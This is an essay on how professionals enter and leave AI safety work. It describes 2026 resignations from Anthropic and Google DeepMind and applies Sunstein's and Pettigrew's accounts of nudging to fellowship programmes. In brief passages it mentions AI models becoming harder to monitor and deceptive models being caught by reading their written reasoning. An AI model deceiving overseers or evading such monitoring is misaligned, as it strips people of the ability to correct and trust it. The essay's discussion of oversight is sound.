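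But opting requires more than awareness. The chooser must also expect the move to change her values, and the motives these professionals gave were mostly values they already had. They worried about catastrophe, wanted to use their experience on problems that mattered, and in some cases felt more responsible since becoming parents. If parenthood changed what a lawyer cares about, then the transformation may have happened when she became a parent, and her move to AI safety some years later may have been an ordinary choice based on her new values.

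Some people also had less reason to stay in their old careers. By 2026, public discussion of AI risk had reached many more professionals, and at about the same time, cuts in government, charities and large technology companies had put experienced people out of work. A civil servant who loses her post and then moves into AI policy has given up less than one who resigns to do so. She may still choose between two futures, but she can't carry on as before.

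Public success stories seldom settle such points. In 2026 BlueDot Impact published "Quitting FinTech for AI Safety", about Milos Borenovic. The title would fit either of the first two histories of the engineer, since she leaves a payments company in both. The piece also shows that the organisations that teach AI safety help choose which stories newcomers hear.

Some people who take jobs in AI safety may not have changed in any important way. Apollo Research, like any company of its size, needs someone to run its hiring and operations. According to *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, the announcement of a panel she spoke on, its manager for this work, Joping Chai, came from outside the AI safety community. She had worked for a consultancy, an online shopping company and Singapore's Public Service Division. The announcement doesn't mention her values, so she may care about AI risk as much as any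 of her colleagues. But someone could do similar work for all four employers without becoming a different person. Surveys of how people "got involved" are likely to miss people who do so, since they may never think of themselves as involved in AI safety.

### Entrants before and after the courses

Someone who wanted to work on AI safety in 2015 had few small first steps available. The oldest of the 17 programmes that Thomas-Walters audited began in 2018. Justin Shovelain, an early researcher, started reading a mailing list about the subject around 2003 and chose his university courses to suit it. People like him and Hobbhahn had to be convinced before there was much to join, and then had to work out for themselves how to prepare. Those conditions favour converting, or at least deciding early.

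By the first half of the 2020s there were student groups, free courses, retreats and fellowships, and people at each could recommend the next. Adam and Gabe entered during this period and are among the best examples of drifting in the table. University groups were also the top influence in the 2023 survey. Students with no career yet gave up little at each step and could fit the whole route into their holidays.

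The newcomers of 2025 and 2026 include many more mid-career people than before. They hear about AI safety from a recommended video, the news or a careers adviser. Among effective altruists, the share who first heard of the movement through LessWrong, the rationalist community's forum, fell from 39% in 2014 to under 10% in 2024, while the share who first heard of it through 80,000 Hours rose from about 3–5% to 16%. A forum reader can spend years on the arguments before realising that they bear on her job, but someone who comes through a careers organisation faces the question of changing jobs almost at once, and so is less likely to drift past it without deciding.

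This would suggest that recent entrants convert and opt more often than earlier ones, then knowingly take a long series of small steps. Marais and the professionals who left good jobs fit this pattern. However, people trying to get in write partly to persuade employers, and they stress their conviction. The earlier entrants spoke to a funder after they had succeeded, and were thinking about what had helped them. This may explain some of the difference between the generations.

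Marais was also describing more recent events, about six months old, and could still list the volunteering, the two advice calls and the commercial projects that supported her. Hobbhahn's summary covers more than a decade in a few sentences. If Marais tells her story again in 2036, she may mention the video and leave out most of the rest.

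## How do people leave AI safety work?

A person can leave an employer, leave the field or stop believing in its purpose without doing either of the other two. An engineer who tests AI models for one organisation may leave to run the same tests for another. She may instead go to write hospital software, still convinced that advanced AI is dangerous. Or she may lose that conviction but keep her job because she likes her colleagues and needs the salary.

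Newspapers mostly cover people who leave an employer, because a resignation has a date and often a letter. To classify a resignation, you also have to find out whether the person has left the field and what they now believe.

### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

The best-known resignation of 2026 was from AI development, not AI safety work. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, quit Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, on 8 September. He wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is out. He had spent three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, International Business Times reported in *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us All by 2030*. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns its general abilities from an enormous body of text, so improving it makes models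 more capable. Coxon left because of the same worry that brings other people into AI safety.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI, had similarly left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks. He had assumed general AI was decades away, but had concluded that it might arrive much sooner (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many others didn't?*). Departures like his are gains for AI safety, not losses.

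Coxon says he first decided only to leave, thinking "I can't be part of this anymore", and later concluded that resigning publicly might do some good. His decision to leave sounds like a conversion, since staying no longer seemed possible to him, while going public was an ordinary choice about how to do some good.

He told Axios, for its *Scoop* (2026), that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that models were becoming harder to monitor while the pressure to win was growing, so he expected the company to cut corners later. Whether his values changed depends on what he thought when he took his first pretraining job, at about 24. If he already believed that AI could be catastrophic and that careful people should build it, he has only changed his mind about whether a careful company can avoid racing. Perhaps he was testing that when he moved to Anthropic,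 which has a reputation for caution, and four months there were enough to change his mind.

He lost his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before the six-month mark, when employees' first shares become theirs. He kept his OpenAI shares. He could have waited, but leaving early may have made him more credible, since, as he pointed out, he now had nothing to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation. Giving up money is better evidence of conviction than a phrase in a job interview. He could still reverse the decision, because many companies want people who can do pretraining. Saying in public that both of his former employers were gambling with people's lives probably made it harder to go back than giving up the shares did.

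Some of Coxon's colleagues agreed with him and stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, the company's scalable oversight lead according to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026), called Coxon's thread very worth reading. Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, found it broadly accurate.

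So belief in the danger doesn't by itself explain who leaves. People's jobs may explain some of it, because someone who fears the technology has a clearer reason to stop making it more powerful than to stop trying to make it safe. People with the same fears can also disagree about whether to build the technology, and neither position requires a change of values. According to Coxon, Anthropic's staff think nobody else will act responsibly, so they must build it themselves. He calls that a gamble that no private company should take.

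### Alex Turner and the Pentagon contract

Alex Turner began moving into the field when he read *Superintelligence* in 2017. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), his long account of leaving Google's AI laboratory, starts in January, when officers of the US Department of Homeland Security shot dead at least two people. Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to one of the department's agencies through other firms, and tried to make it stop. The Pentagon was also pressing AI companies to accept contracts that allowed any lawful use. He thought such a contract could lead to autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, so he tried to stop Google from signing one.

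Turner emailed three chief executives. At a conference in Paris, he lobbied Stuart Russell, whose research centre he had worked at for years. He had lunch with Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and an oversight body. In late April, news broke that Google had signed. Turner couldn't work any more: "My brain said 'no.'" When he next went to the office, it felt like going back to his old high school.

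Turner had been thinking about leaving since February, when he realised that Google would probably sign, so his decision seems less like a conversion than the engineer's in the meeting about the checkout button. He thinks that without the deal he would have stayed a few more months. A comment under the essay, evidently his own, mentions a forecast he had recorded on 1 January about whether he would leave during 2026, so the question had been open for at least two months before the answer came to him. Exhaustion may also have contributed, as he had spent three months asking people for help and nearly all of them had declined.

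His values don't seem to have changed. He opposed autonomous weapons before the contract and wanted his employer to keep the commitments it had already made. He also thinks the contract adds to the danger from AI itself. One of the best ways to catch a deceptive model is to read its written reasoning, and he expects nobody with the right training will do this on the military's isolated networks.

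Turner did become willing to go further for those values. He writes that his anger in January pushed him past what he had thought a "responsible" research scientist does, and that he doesn't understand why this happens to some people and not to others. What caused the anger looks like the outside trigger that Fisch thought every deep change needs. But Turner also kept renewing his anger, with a regular phone reminder to look at a photograph of one of the people who died.

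In February Turner had thought that he might do better AI safety work elsewhere, but when he published the essay on 15 July he was unemployed and had declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team. He has left an employer and could presumably return to the field. The essay may have hurt him more than the resignation did, because it criticises Russell, Dean and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, by name.

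### Other departures over the same contract

Two more researchers resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026. Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* (2026) reports that one of them, Andreas Kirsch, thought Google's oversight too weak for military and classified use. He had already reached a related conclusion in his essay "Trust is not Governance", which Turner's essay cites. He published it more than two months before he resigned, which fits a considered decision better than a sudden conviction.

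Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left Google DeepMind after three years. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, stresses that she resigned over existing military contracts, not fears of an AI apocalypse. She wrote to colleagues that she no longer believed the technology would do more good than harm. Her belief about the technology had changed, but she apparently judged it by standards she already had.

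Jeff Dean's exit shows how easily an observer can attribute a motive to someone who leaves. Dean had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support autonomous weapons, and Turner argued in his essay that Dean should explain himself, renounce the pledge or quit. In August, Dean left to found a start-up with three colleagues, saying they wanted the fun and freedom of doing so. Turner added a note to his essay praising Dean for honouring the pledge, but acknowledged that no public information linked the departure to the contract. The pledge may have required Dean to leave, but that doesn't show that he left because of it.

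### Mrinank Sharma's letter

Mrinank Sharma probably came closer to opting than anyone else whose resignation made the news. He left Anthropic in February 2026 and published his farewell letter to colleagues as *Why I Left Anthropic* (Sharma, 2026). He had joined two years earlier, straight from his doctorate, to contribute to AI safety. He says he worked on why AI models flatter their users, defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and one of the first AI safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). He left to write, perhaps to take a degree in poetry, and to spend more time on coaching and group work, without knowing what would come next.

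He left his employer, and possibly the field, while still believing that the world was in peril from AI and several other crises. Like an opter, he expected to change. He wanted to set aside the structures that had held him for years and see what emerged without them. He also still saw good in what he was leaving and praised his colleagues' kindness and determination, though people usually praise their colleagues in farewell letters.

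Other parts of the letter sound more like self-surrender. He writes that what he must do "becomes clear" through listening, and he quotes a Mary Oliver poem about one day knowing what you had to do. He recalls reading it to colleagues in August 2024, eighteen months before he left. That may mean his conviction had been growing for a long time, or only that he likes the poem.

Sharma also wants to treat poetic truth and scientific truth as equally valid ways of knowing. If he came to that view recently, his standards of evidence changed, which is the sort of change Ullmann-Margalit had in mind. But he credits the phrase "ways of knowing" to a Buddhist teacher who had long inspired him, and he wants work that uses more of what is particular to him. He may have valued these things all along in a job that left little room for them. He ends with a William Stafford poem about a thread that stays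 the same while everything around it changes, so he seems to see himself as the same person he always was. Converts tend to revise their past, though, and we can't tell from the letter what he valued when he arrived.

### OpenAI in 2024

The resignations of 2026 had a precedent at OpenAI in 2024. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its "superalignment" team, resigned that May. The team's job was to find ways of controlling AI more capable than all humans combined. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) reported that eight more researchers had left by August, including John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined in 2022, had quit in April.

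Leike blamed his employer's priorities, which suggests that his own hadn't changed. Others on the list may have had different reasons, such as better pay or a shorter commute. Turner says that people who leave a top AI company often go straight to another, usually for a large bonus.

The table sets out what the leavers' statements support.

| Person | Work before leaving | Left the field? | Belief about AI | Closest description |
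|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Pretraining | Was never in it | Could cause extinction | Conviction, then an ordinary choice to go public |
| Turner | AI safety research | Unemployed in July 2026 | Still an existential risk | Ordinary departure after long weighing |
| Sharma | AI safety research | Possibly | One of several grave dangers | Perhaps opting |
| Kirsch | AI research | Not known | Too poorly governed for military use | Ordinary departure |
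| Liguori | Research engineering | Not known | No longer a net benefit | Changed belief, same standards |
| Leike | AI safety research | Not known from his statement | Safety needs a higher priority | Ordinary departure |

### Losing the belief

None of these people left because they had come to think the danger was exaggerated, as a counter-convert would. Turner and Leike left their employers because they still believed in the purpose that had brought them there, whereas Koestler gave up communism when he left the party. They are more like people who leave a church because it has betrayed the faith than people who lose their faith.

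According to Ben-Menahem, people usually give up an ideology after seeing where it has led. Liguori resembles Koestler in this way, because she lost her belief in the benefits of AI after seeing what the military might do with it. But losing that belief makes a person more worried about AI, whereas a counter-convert would be less worried.

These resignations don't show that counter-conversion is rare. They made the news largely because they were warnings, and someone who stops worrying has no warning to give. She may also be reluctant to say publicly that she thinks her friends are wasting their careers. But ex-believers can be in demand, as former communists were during the Cold War, and critics of AI safety would welcome a researcher who now found the fears overblown.

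If such accounts do appear, the order of events will matter. Suppose someone spends a year applying for AI safety jobs, gets none, returns to web design and then decides that the danger was never very great. She may have found a flaw in the argument, or she may have found it easier to give up the belief than to keep thinking that she couldn't help with the most important problem in the world. A message she wrote before the last rejection would help to show whether her doubts came first.

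### Drifting away without resigning

An engineer who drifted into AI safety work could drift out of it in the same way. Her team tests models for dangerous behaviour, and a colleague asks her to help make the tests run faster. The faster tests are also useful for measuring ordinary performance, so she joins the group that measures it. Two years later, she is helping to make models more capable. She never resigned, and her employer and job title may be the same as before.

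Companies can also move people out of AI safety work by reassigning them. When the policy researcher Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, part of what he oversaw passed to the company's new chief economist. Fortune (2024) noted that month that he hadn't specified how OpenAI was redeploying the rest of his staff. Any of them moved to unrelated work would have left the field without deciding to.

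In the early MATS survey, three alumni, about 4% of those who answered, were working on AI capabilities, but others who had made that move may have been less willing to tell a safety programme about it. About 13 more were working on neither capabilities nor alignment and control. Some of them may have drifted away from safety work, while others may never have meant to stay.

Measuring how many people lose their commitment over the years is harder. The 2024 survey of effective altruists is little help, because people who have left the movement are unlikely to answer it. Researchers would have to follow up with a group of committed people several years later, including those who had stopped replying to emails. They would also have to ask about work and belief separately, because some people leave the field but still fear AI, while others keep working in it after they stop caring.

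People's commitments can also weaken while they stay where they are. Turner describes this at Google DeepMind, although his subject is the military use of AI and the executives he describes don't do AI safety research. DeepMind accepted Google's purchase in 2014 on a promise that nobody would use its technology for weapons. In 2018 Hassabis and his co-founders signed the pledge against autonomous weapons. They also tried and failed to make DeepMind semi-independent within Google. In February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote the announcement of new principles that no longer ruled out weapons, and the contract for any lawful use followed in 2026.

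Hassabis denies that his principles have changed. He says the benefits must still substantially outweigh the risks, and that the world has become more dangerous. If so, he has changed a belief about the world, not his values. He has also said that people have to move "from idealist to realist, but hopefully still with your values". Turner replies that a real principle has to bind you in advance, or you will find reasons to drop it when the benefits look large enough.

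Hassabis and Turner disagree about how much authority a person's earlier self should have. Hassabis thinks that anyone who draws firm lines years ahead will probably draw them in the wrong places, which is a reason to trust the later self, who knows more. Turner points out that the later self has shares, friendships and a self-image tied to the company. Both have a point, and the engineer who drifted in would have faced the same difficulty with any rule she had set herself at the start. A pledge at least leaves a dated record of what a person thought, so others can see that her views have changed even if she doesn't notice it herself.

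### Leaving without deciding

Many people probably leave because there are no jobs for them. If the field keeps adding about 230 jobs a year, its average between 2022 and 2025, there will be one new job for every ten fellows it expects to train in 2026.

That ratio understates fellows' chances, because some fellows are students who don't want a job yet, some people hold more than one fellowship, departures open up posts, and the staff count leaves out many employers. But even if three times as many posts opened, seven in ten fellows would not get one that year. Many of them could return to their old work, or take whatever job comes up, with their beliefs and values unchanged. The same would happen to someone whose grant ran out or whose team closed. These exits are like the accidents and call-ups that Ullmann-Margalit left out of her account.

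Leaving AI safety work involuntarily can still lead to a deep change later. For example, a web designer might volunteer for a year, run out of savings, and go back to clients she no longer finds interesting. She may then spend years deciding how much of the life she began as a volunteer to keep.

### Who gets heard

Nobody seems to keep a register of people who leave AI safety work, so which cases are known depends on publicity, and that varies enormously. More than 100 million people or accounts had viewed Coxon's post within days. Leike's post got 6.1 million views in 2024, although Lichtenberg calls the two posts nearly identical, and Sharma's letter got about 1 million in its first two days. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, because public opinion had turned against data centres during 2026. He adds that people find a claim more plausible once they see it everywhere,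 whether or not it is true, so the size of Coxon's audience isn't evidence that he was more credible than Hinton or Sharma.

Turner's essay shows how patchy the public record is. In July he knew of only one other person who had left Google over the contract, René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security. Three weeks later, Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that multiple employees had publicly said they resigned over it. Turner, Mayrhofer, Kirsch and Liguori can be identified by name, and others may have left quietly. But more than 600 employees had signed a letter asking Google's chief executive to refuse classified work, so far more objectors probably stayed than left.

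People who threaten to resign together may never do it, even if they still care. Turner explains why in a note. The company can offer the most senior members large bonuses, nobody can be sure how committed the others are, and each member doubts that leaving alone would change anything.

People seem to enter and leave AI safety work in different ways, but the difference may reflect how their accounts were gathered. Four of the twelve entrants whose accounts were detailed enough to examine had probably drifted in, and none had clearly opted. Among the leavers, nobody clearly drifted, one may have opted, and most changed employers while their values stayed the same. Bergal asked successful people how they had got where they were, which brings out gradual histories. Reporters noticed people who had resigned in protest, which is a deliberate act rather than a drift. To find people who drifted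 out, researchers would have to seek them out, perhaps by contacting fellows from 2021 or 2022 who now do something else.

Turner is the only person here with detailed accounts of both his entry and his exit. In 2017 a book convinced him, but he tested whether the work would suit him before committing. In 2026 a killing moved him, but he spent months testing whether his employer would change before he left. Each time, a sudden conviction started a slow, careful process, and a short summary of either decision would have made him sound like a convert.

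## May employers and training programmes steer people into a life-changing choice?

In a note to *Big Decisions*, Ullmann-Margalit pointed out that decisions can be rare in one person's life but common across a society. She therefore suggested also looking at big decisions from an institution's point of view, and asking which incentives and arrangements would lead people to choose a certain way. Her examples were encouraging people to follow Mother Teresa, or to become legal service lawyers instead of corporate ones. She left open whether institutions should do this.

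Organisations that recruit for AI safety already steer people into the field by offering free courses, paying stipends, running fellowships and hiring former fellows. Someone who runs a fellowship has watched many people make a choice that each of them may face only once, so she can probably predict better than applicants can how it will change them. But she also wants them to stay in the field, and she may have acquired her own values in the same way.

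### Better off by whose judgment?

Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler popularised the word "nudge" for changing how a choice is presented while leaving every option open. For example, people tend to favour the first thing they see, so a cafeteria can list healthy dishes first. The usual defence is that most customers already want to be healthy, and the menu helps them act on that wish.

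*Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) examines the standard behind this defence, that a nudge should make people better off by their own judgment. In two of its cases, the nudge helps a man get a result he already wanted. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medicine but forgets, so his doctor sends him text messages. Ted wishes he had never started smoking, and gruesome pictures on the packets get him to stop.

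Mary's case is harder because she would be content with whichever health plan was the default, whether cheap and basic or generous and expensive, and wouldn't switch. Sunstein admits that the standard doesn't determine which of these plans should be the default, although it still excludes any plan she would come to dislike.

A life-changing choice is like Mary's, but with much more at stake. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude that the standard gives no unique answer for transformative experiences, because people might be happy whichever way they choose. Sunstein also recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero has come to love Big Brother. A recruiter should worry if her former fellows regret coming, but if they are glad they came, that may only show that the fellowship changed them.

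### Sunstein's turn to welfare

In *Deciding to Opt* (2023), a chapter of his book *Decisions about Decisions*, Sunstein proposes that when a person's preferences will depend on what she chooses, she should ask which choice would make her life better, rather than which preferences to satisfy.

Psychologists have long described a good life in terms of happiness or a sense of purpose. Sunstein adds psychological richness, meaning varied experiences and perspectives, including some that change one's values. In a comparison summarised in *Beyond pleasurable and meaningful*, the psychologists Oishi and Westgate associate a happy life with comfort, joy and security, a meaningful life with significance, purpose and coherence, and a rich life with interest, novelty and changes of perspective. If richness is part of welfare, the change that made opting puzzling can be a reason to opt.

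This gives the engineer a reason to consider leaving the payments company, but it gives a recruiter little basis for steering people into AI safety. *The assessment of psychological richness, meaning, and happiness with social media text* reports that a substantial minority of people, but not most, regard a psychologically rich life as the ideal one. Even for them, richness doesn't favour AI safety over emigrating or learning the cello. It may also count against staying in AI safety. A fellow who now sees only people who share her new outlook, and explains most of the news by it, has changed her perspective greatly but may have fewer perspectives than before.

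Sunstein's own advice also relies on present preferences. In Rational Reminder's *Episode 266*, a podcast interview about the book, he says people can reason about such choices, and he tells them to ask what would make their lives better, "given what you care about today". His example is a friend who left banking to become a professional athlete, although he wasn't especially good, because it seemed a thrilling adventure. That friend judged the new life by the values he had as a banker. If present values are the test, the decision is again Old Person's, and a recruiter who expects to change those values can't appeal to welfare to override her objections.

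Sunstein also says that people making these choices must consider the well-being of others, which AI safety programmes exist to protect. Some nudges are also meant to benefit others. In another of his cases, a government makes wind power the default, and George stays with it and pays slightly more, though he could switch back to coal. A recruiter could similarly defend her work on the grounds that it benefits strangers, without claiming that it is good for the engineer.

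This defence is more candid, but it is harder to sustain than the one for wind power. George pays a small premium and can leave whenever he likes, whereas the engineer halves her salary and may find it hard to go back. The defence also assumes that the work reduces the danger, which is one of the things the engineer is trying to judge. If the recruiter wants the engineer to make a sacrifice for others, the recruiter should ask for it openly, as a charity asks for a donation.

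### Pettigrew's test for a nudge

Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, tries to repair Sunstein's standard. He imagines a government nudging him to adopt a child when he would rather remain childless. He adopts, his values change, and he is glad he did. By Sunstein's standard the nudge was legitimate, but that conclusion seems wrong to him.

One could instead allow the nudge only if he would welcome it both beforehand and afterwards. Pettigrew shows that this fails too. In a second case, the person nudged slightly prefers parenthood both before and after adopting, but becoming a parent makes him rate his whole life much lower.

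| Case | When he judges | Staying childless | Being a parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy parent | Before deciding | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent | After adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent | Before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent | After adopting | 8 | 12 |

In both cases his values stay the same if he doesn't adopt, so a childless life is worth 12 to him in the happy case and 120 in the unhappy one. Pettigrew therefore asks whether the weighted average of his earlier and later values favours the nudge, both before and after it. Suppose he gives three quarters of the weight to the self who is deciding. Before adopting, he values parenthood in the happy case at (0.75 × 8) + (0.25 × 128) = 38, which is more than 12, so the nudge passes. In the unhappy case he values it at (0.75 × 128) + (0.25 × 12) = 99, which is less than 120, so the nudge fails.

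The first result is surprising, because Pettigrew began by finding this kind of nudge illegitimate. He would answer that the nudge is now acceptable by weights he set himself. But the later enthusiasm is so large that, with these numbers, the nudge passes unless he gives his present self more than about 97% of the weight. The more devoted an experience makes people, the more easily a nudge towards it passes. A movement that reliably produced fervent members would therefore do better on this test than a decent employer whose staff were fairly content.

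Pettigrew allows people to give little weight to a later self they can't recognise as themselves, and none to one whose values they find morally abhorrent. Only the person herself can make these judgments, so a recruiter has to know what they would be. The engineer should move only if her present self has a weight below 0.6, and a recruiter can't tell from her application what weight she would give it.

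The engineer may not know her own weights either. Pettigrew accepts that many people have never set such weights. In that case, he would allow a nudge only with strong evidence that the person would set weights that favoured it if she thought about it. That evidence would mostly be statistics on similar people who had considered the question. A programme's satisfied alumni are the wrong sample, because they judge by their later values. A better sample would include people who thought hard about the move and declined.

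Pettigrew thinks a government should not steer a person who might have set her weights either way. He objects to a powerful body shaping the goals of the people under its power, as party propaganda in schools does. He doesn't base this objection on autonomy, since she may sincerely endorse her new values on reflection.

Pettigrew suggests that his objection may extend beyond governments to any actor with great power over someone's life. A newcomer can ignore a fellowship's advertisements, and its stipend isn't strictly a nudge, because it gives her a new option instead of rearranging the old ones. But the largest funder of AI safety work supports many of the programmes that newcomers pass through, and an employer has a good deal of power over someone who has used up her savings to enter the field. The objection therefore gets stronger as a newcomer gets further into the field.

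### What the ladder does to different people

Sunstein compares a good nudge to a GPS device, which finds a better route than the driver would but lets her choose the destination. Programmes that take people from a free course to a stipend, fellowship and job easily meet this standard for entrants such as Max and Marais, because they already cared about AI safety when they began looking for a way in.

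The ladder can also help someone who is opting. A paid fellowship lets her find out, rather than guess, whether she is good at the work and what her colleagues would be like. The stipend lets people without savings try the work too. If the fellowship closed, the payments company would still shape the engineer's values. As Pettigrew notes, most liberals accept that nobody determines her ends entirely by herself.

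The case against the ladder concerns drifters such as Adam, whose reading group led by stages to a job. If each step changed what he cared about, the ladder helped to produce the values that now lead him to approve of it. This could happen even if he reasoned well at every step. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that people can reason well while someone nudges them, and that this is itself a danger because designers can rely on people to guide themselves towards the designers' ends.

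Nobody knows how often this happens, even with the alumni surveys. An organiser can't reliably tell from an application whether someone is convinced or drifting, so the best safeguards protect drifters while placing little burden on convinced applicants.

### Four safeguards

The case for the ladder treats each step as a trial, and a trial is worth much less if a person can't act on a bad result. The right to leave isn't enough. *Brave New Nudge*, a Cosmos Institute essay, warns that someone may keep the freedom to opt out after losing the ability to judge whether she should. The engineer might also need practical help, such as a fellowship short enough to take as unpaid leave, or a month's pay afterwards if she goes home. Programmes could also publish what happened to fellows who left the field, and count a well-informed refusal as a success.

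**Contact with critics.** Sunstein's standard, as Pettigrew explains it, concerns what a person would think if she had all the relevant evidence. Fellows who hear only from people who stayed lack some of that evidence. In the interview, Sunstein describes experiments in which people believed reports that they were cleverer or better looking than they had thought, but dismissed less flattering ones. A fellow who already hopes to stay may dismiss critics in the same way, so she should hear from them before and during the fellowship. Sunstein also quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's advice to consult someone who likes you but doesn't care about your feelings. A fellow's mentor may like her but still be a poor choice, because he may want to hire her.

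A stipend should continue for its full term whatever the fellow concludes. If she would lose her income by expressing doubts, she has a reason to hide them and perhaps a motive to stop having them. She also learns to talk like a convert, which makes it harder for the organiser to find out how the programme is changing people. This is harder to apply to jobs, since an employer may reasonably want someone who cares about the purpose of the work. But the employer could judge a candidate by what she says she would do in the post, without asking her to profess a view about how likely catastrophe is.

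**A clear point of decision.** Pettigrew thinks the bar for a legitimate nudge is high because governments rarely know enough about how people weigh their past, present and future values. A fellowship programme can ask its fellows, and it should ask twice because the answers may differ. Before the fellowship, an organiser could tell the engineer that many fellows don't return to their old work, and ask whether she would be content to become one of them. At the end, the organiser could show her the first answer and ask again, so that a drifter would have to face the same choice as an opter.

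A fellow who is offered a job might prefer not to decide yet. Sunstein, in *Requiring Active Choosing Is A Form of Paternalism*, points out that forcing people to choose when they would rather not also overrides their wishes. He finds it more attractive to ask people to choose but let them fall back on a default. For this fellow, the default should be to go home with the offer still open for a few months, because that is easier to undo than taking the job.

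The programme should also help the engineer see her old life and the new one side by side. Sunstein explains that people may prefer one house when they see two on different days and the other when they see them together. He thinks judging things separately is usually better, because after buying something people seldom keep comparing it with what they turned down. But opters do, so the engineer has more reason to compare both lives directly. In the last week of a fellowship, she has one offer in front of her and has spent three months not thinking about the promotion she might have had.

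MATS already asks applicants about their motivation, but only while they are competing for a place. The job counts that MATS and BlueDot publish don't show whether fellows met a critic or had help to leave. In hiring, the third safeguard is missing in places, since some recruiters judge candidates' values by the events they have attended and the words they use. An applicant who wants to know about the other three will probably have to ask. If an organiser can name several former fellows who left, and put her in touch with one, the organiser has probably thought about the problem.

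Recruiters who put speed first, as Ryan Kidd does at MATS, may object that every month of delay matters if the danger is near, but asking two questions and arranging one conversation with a critic would take only days. Some people who would otherwise have drifted in and done good work would decline, which is a real loss. But the field expects to train far more fellows in 2026 than it has jobs for, so in many cases another candidate could take the post.
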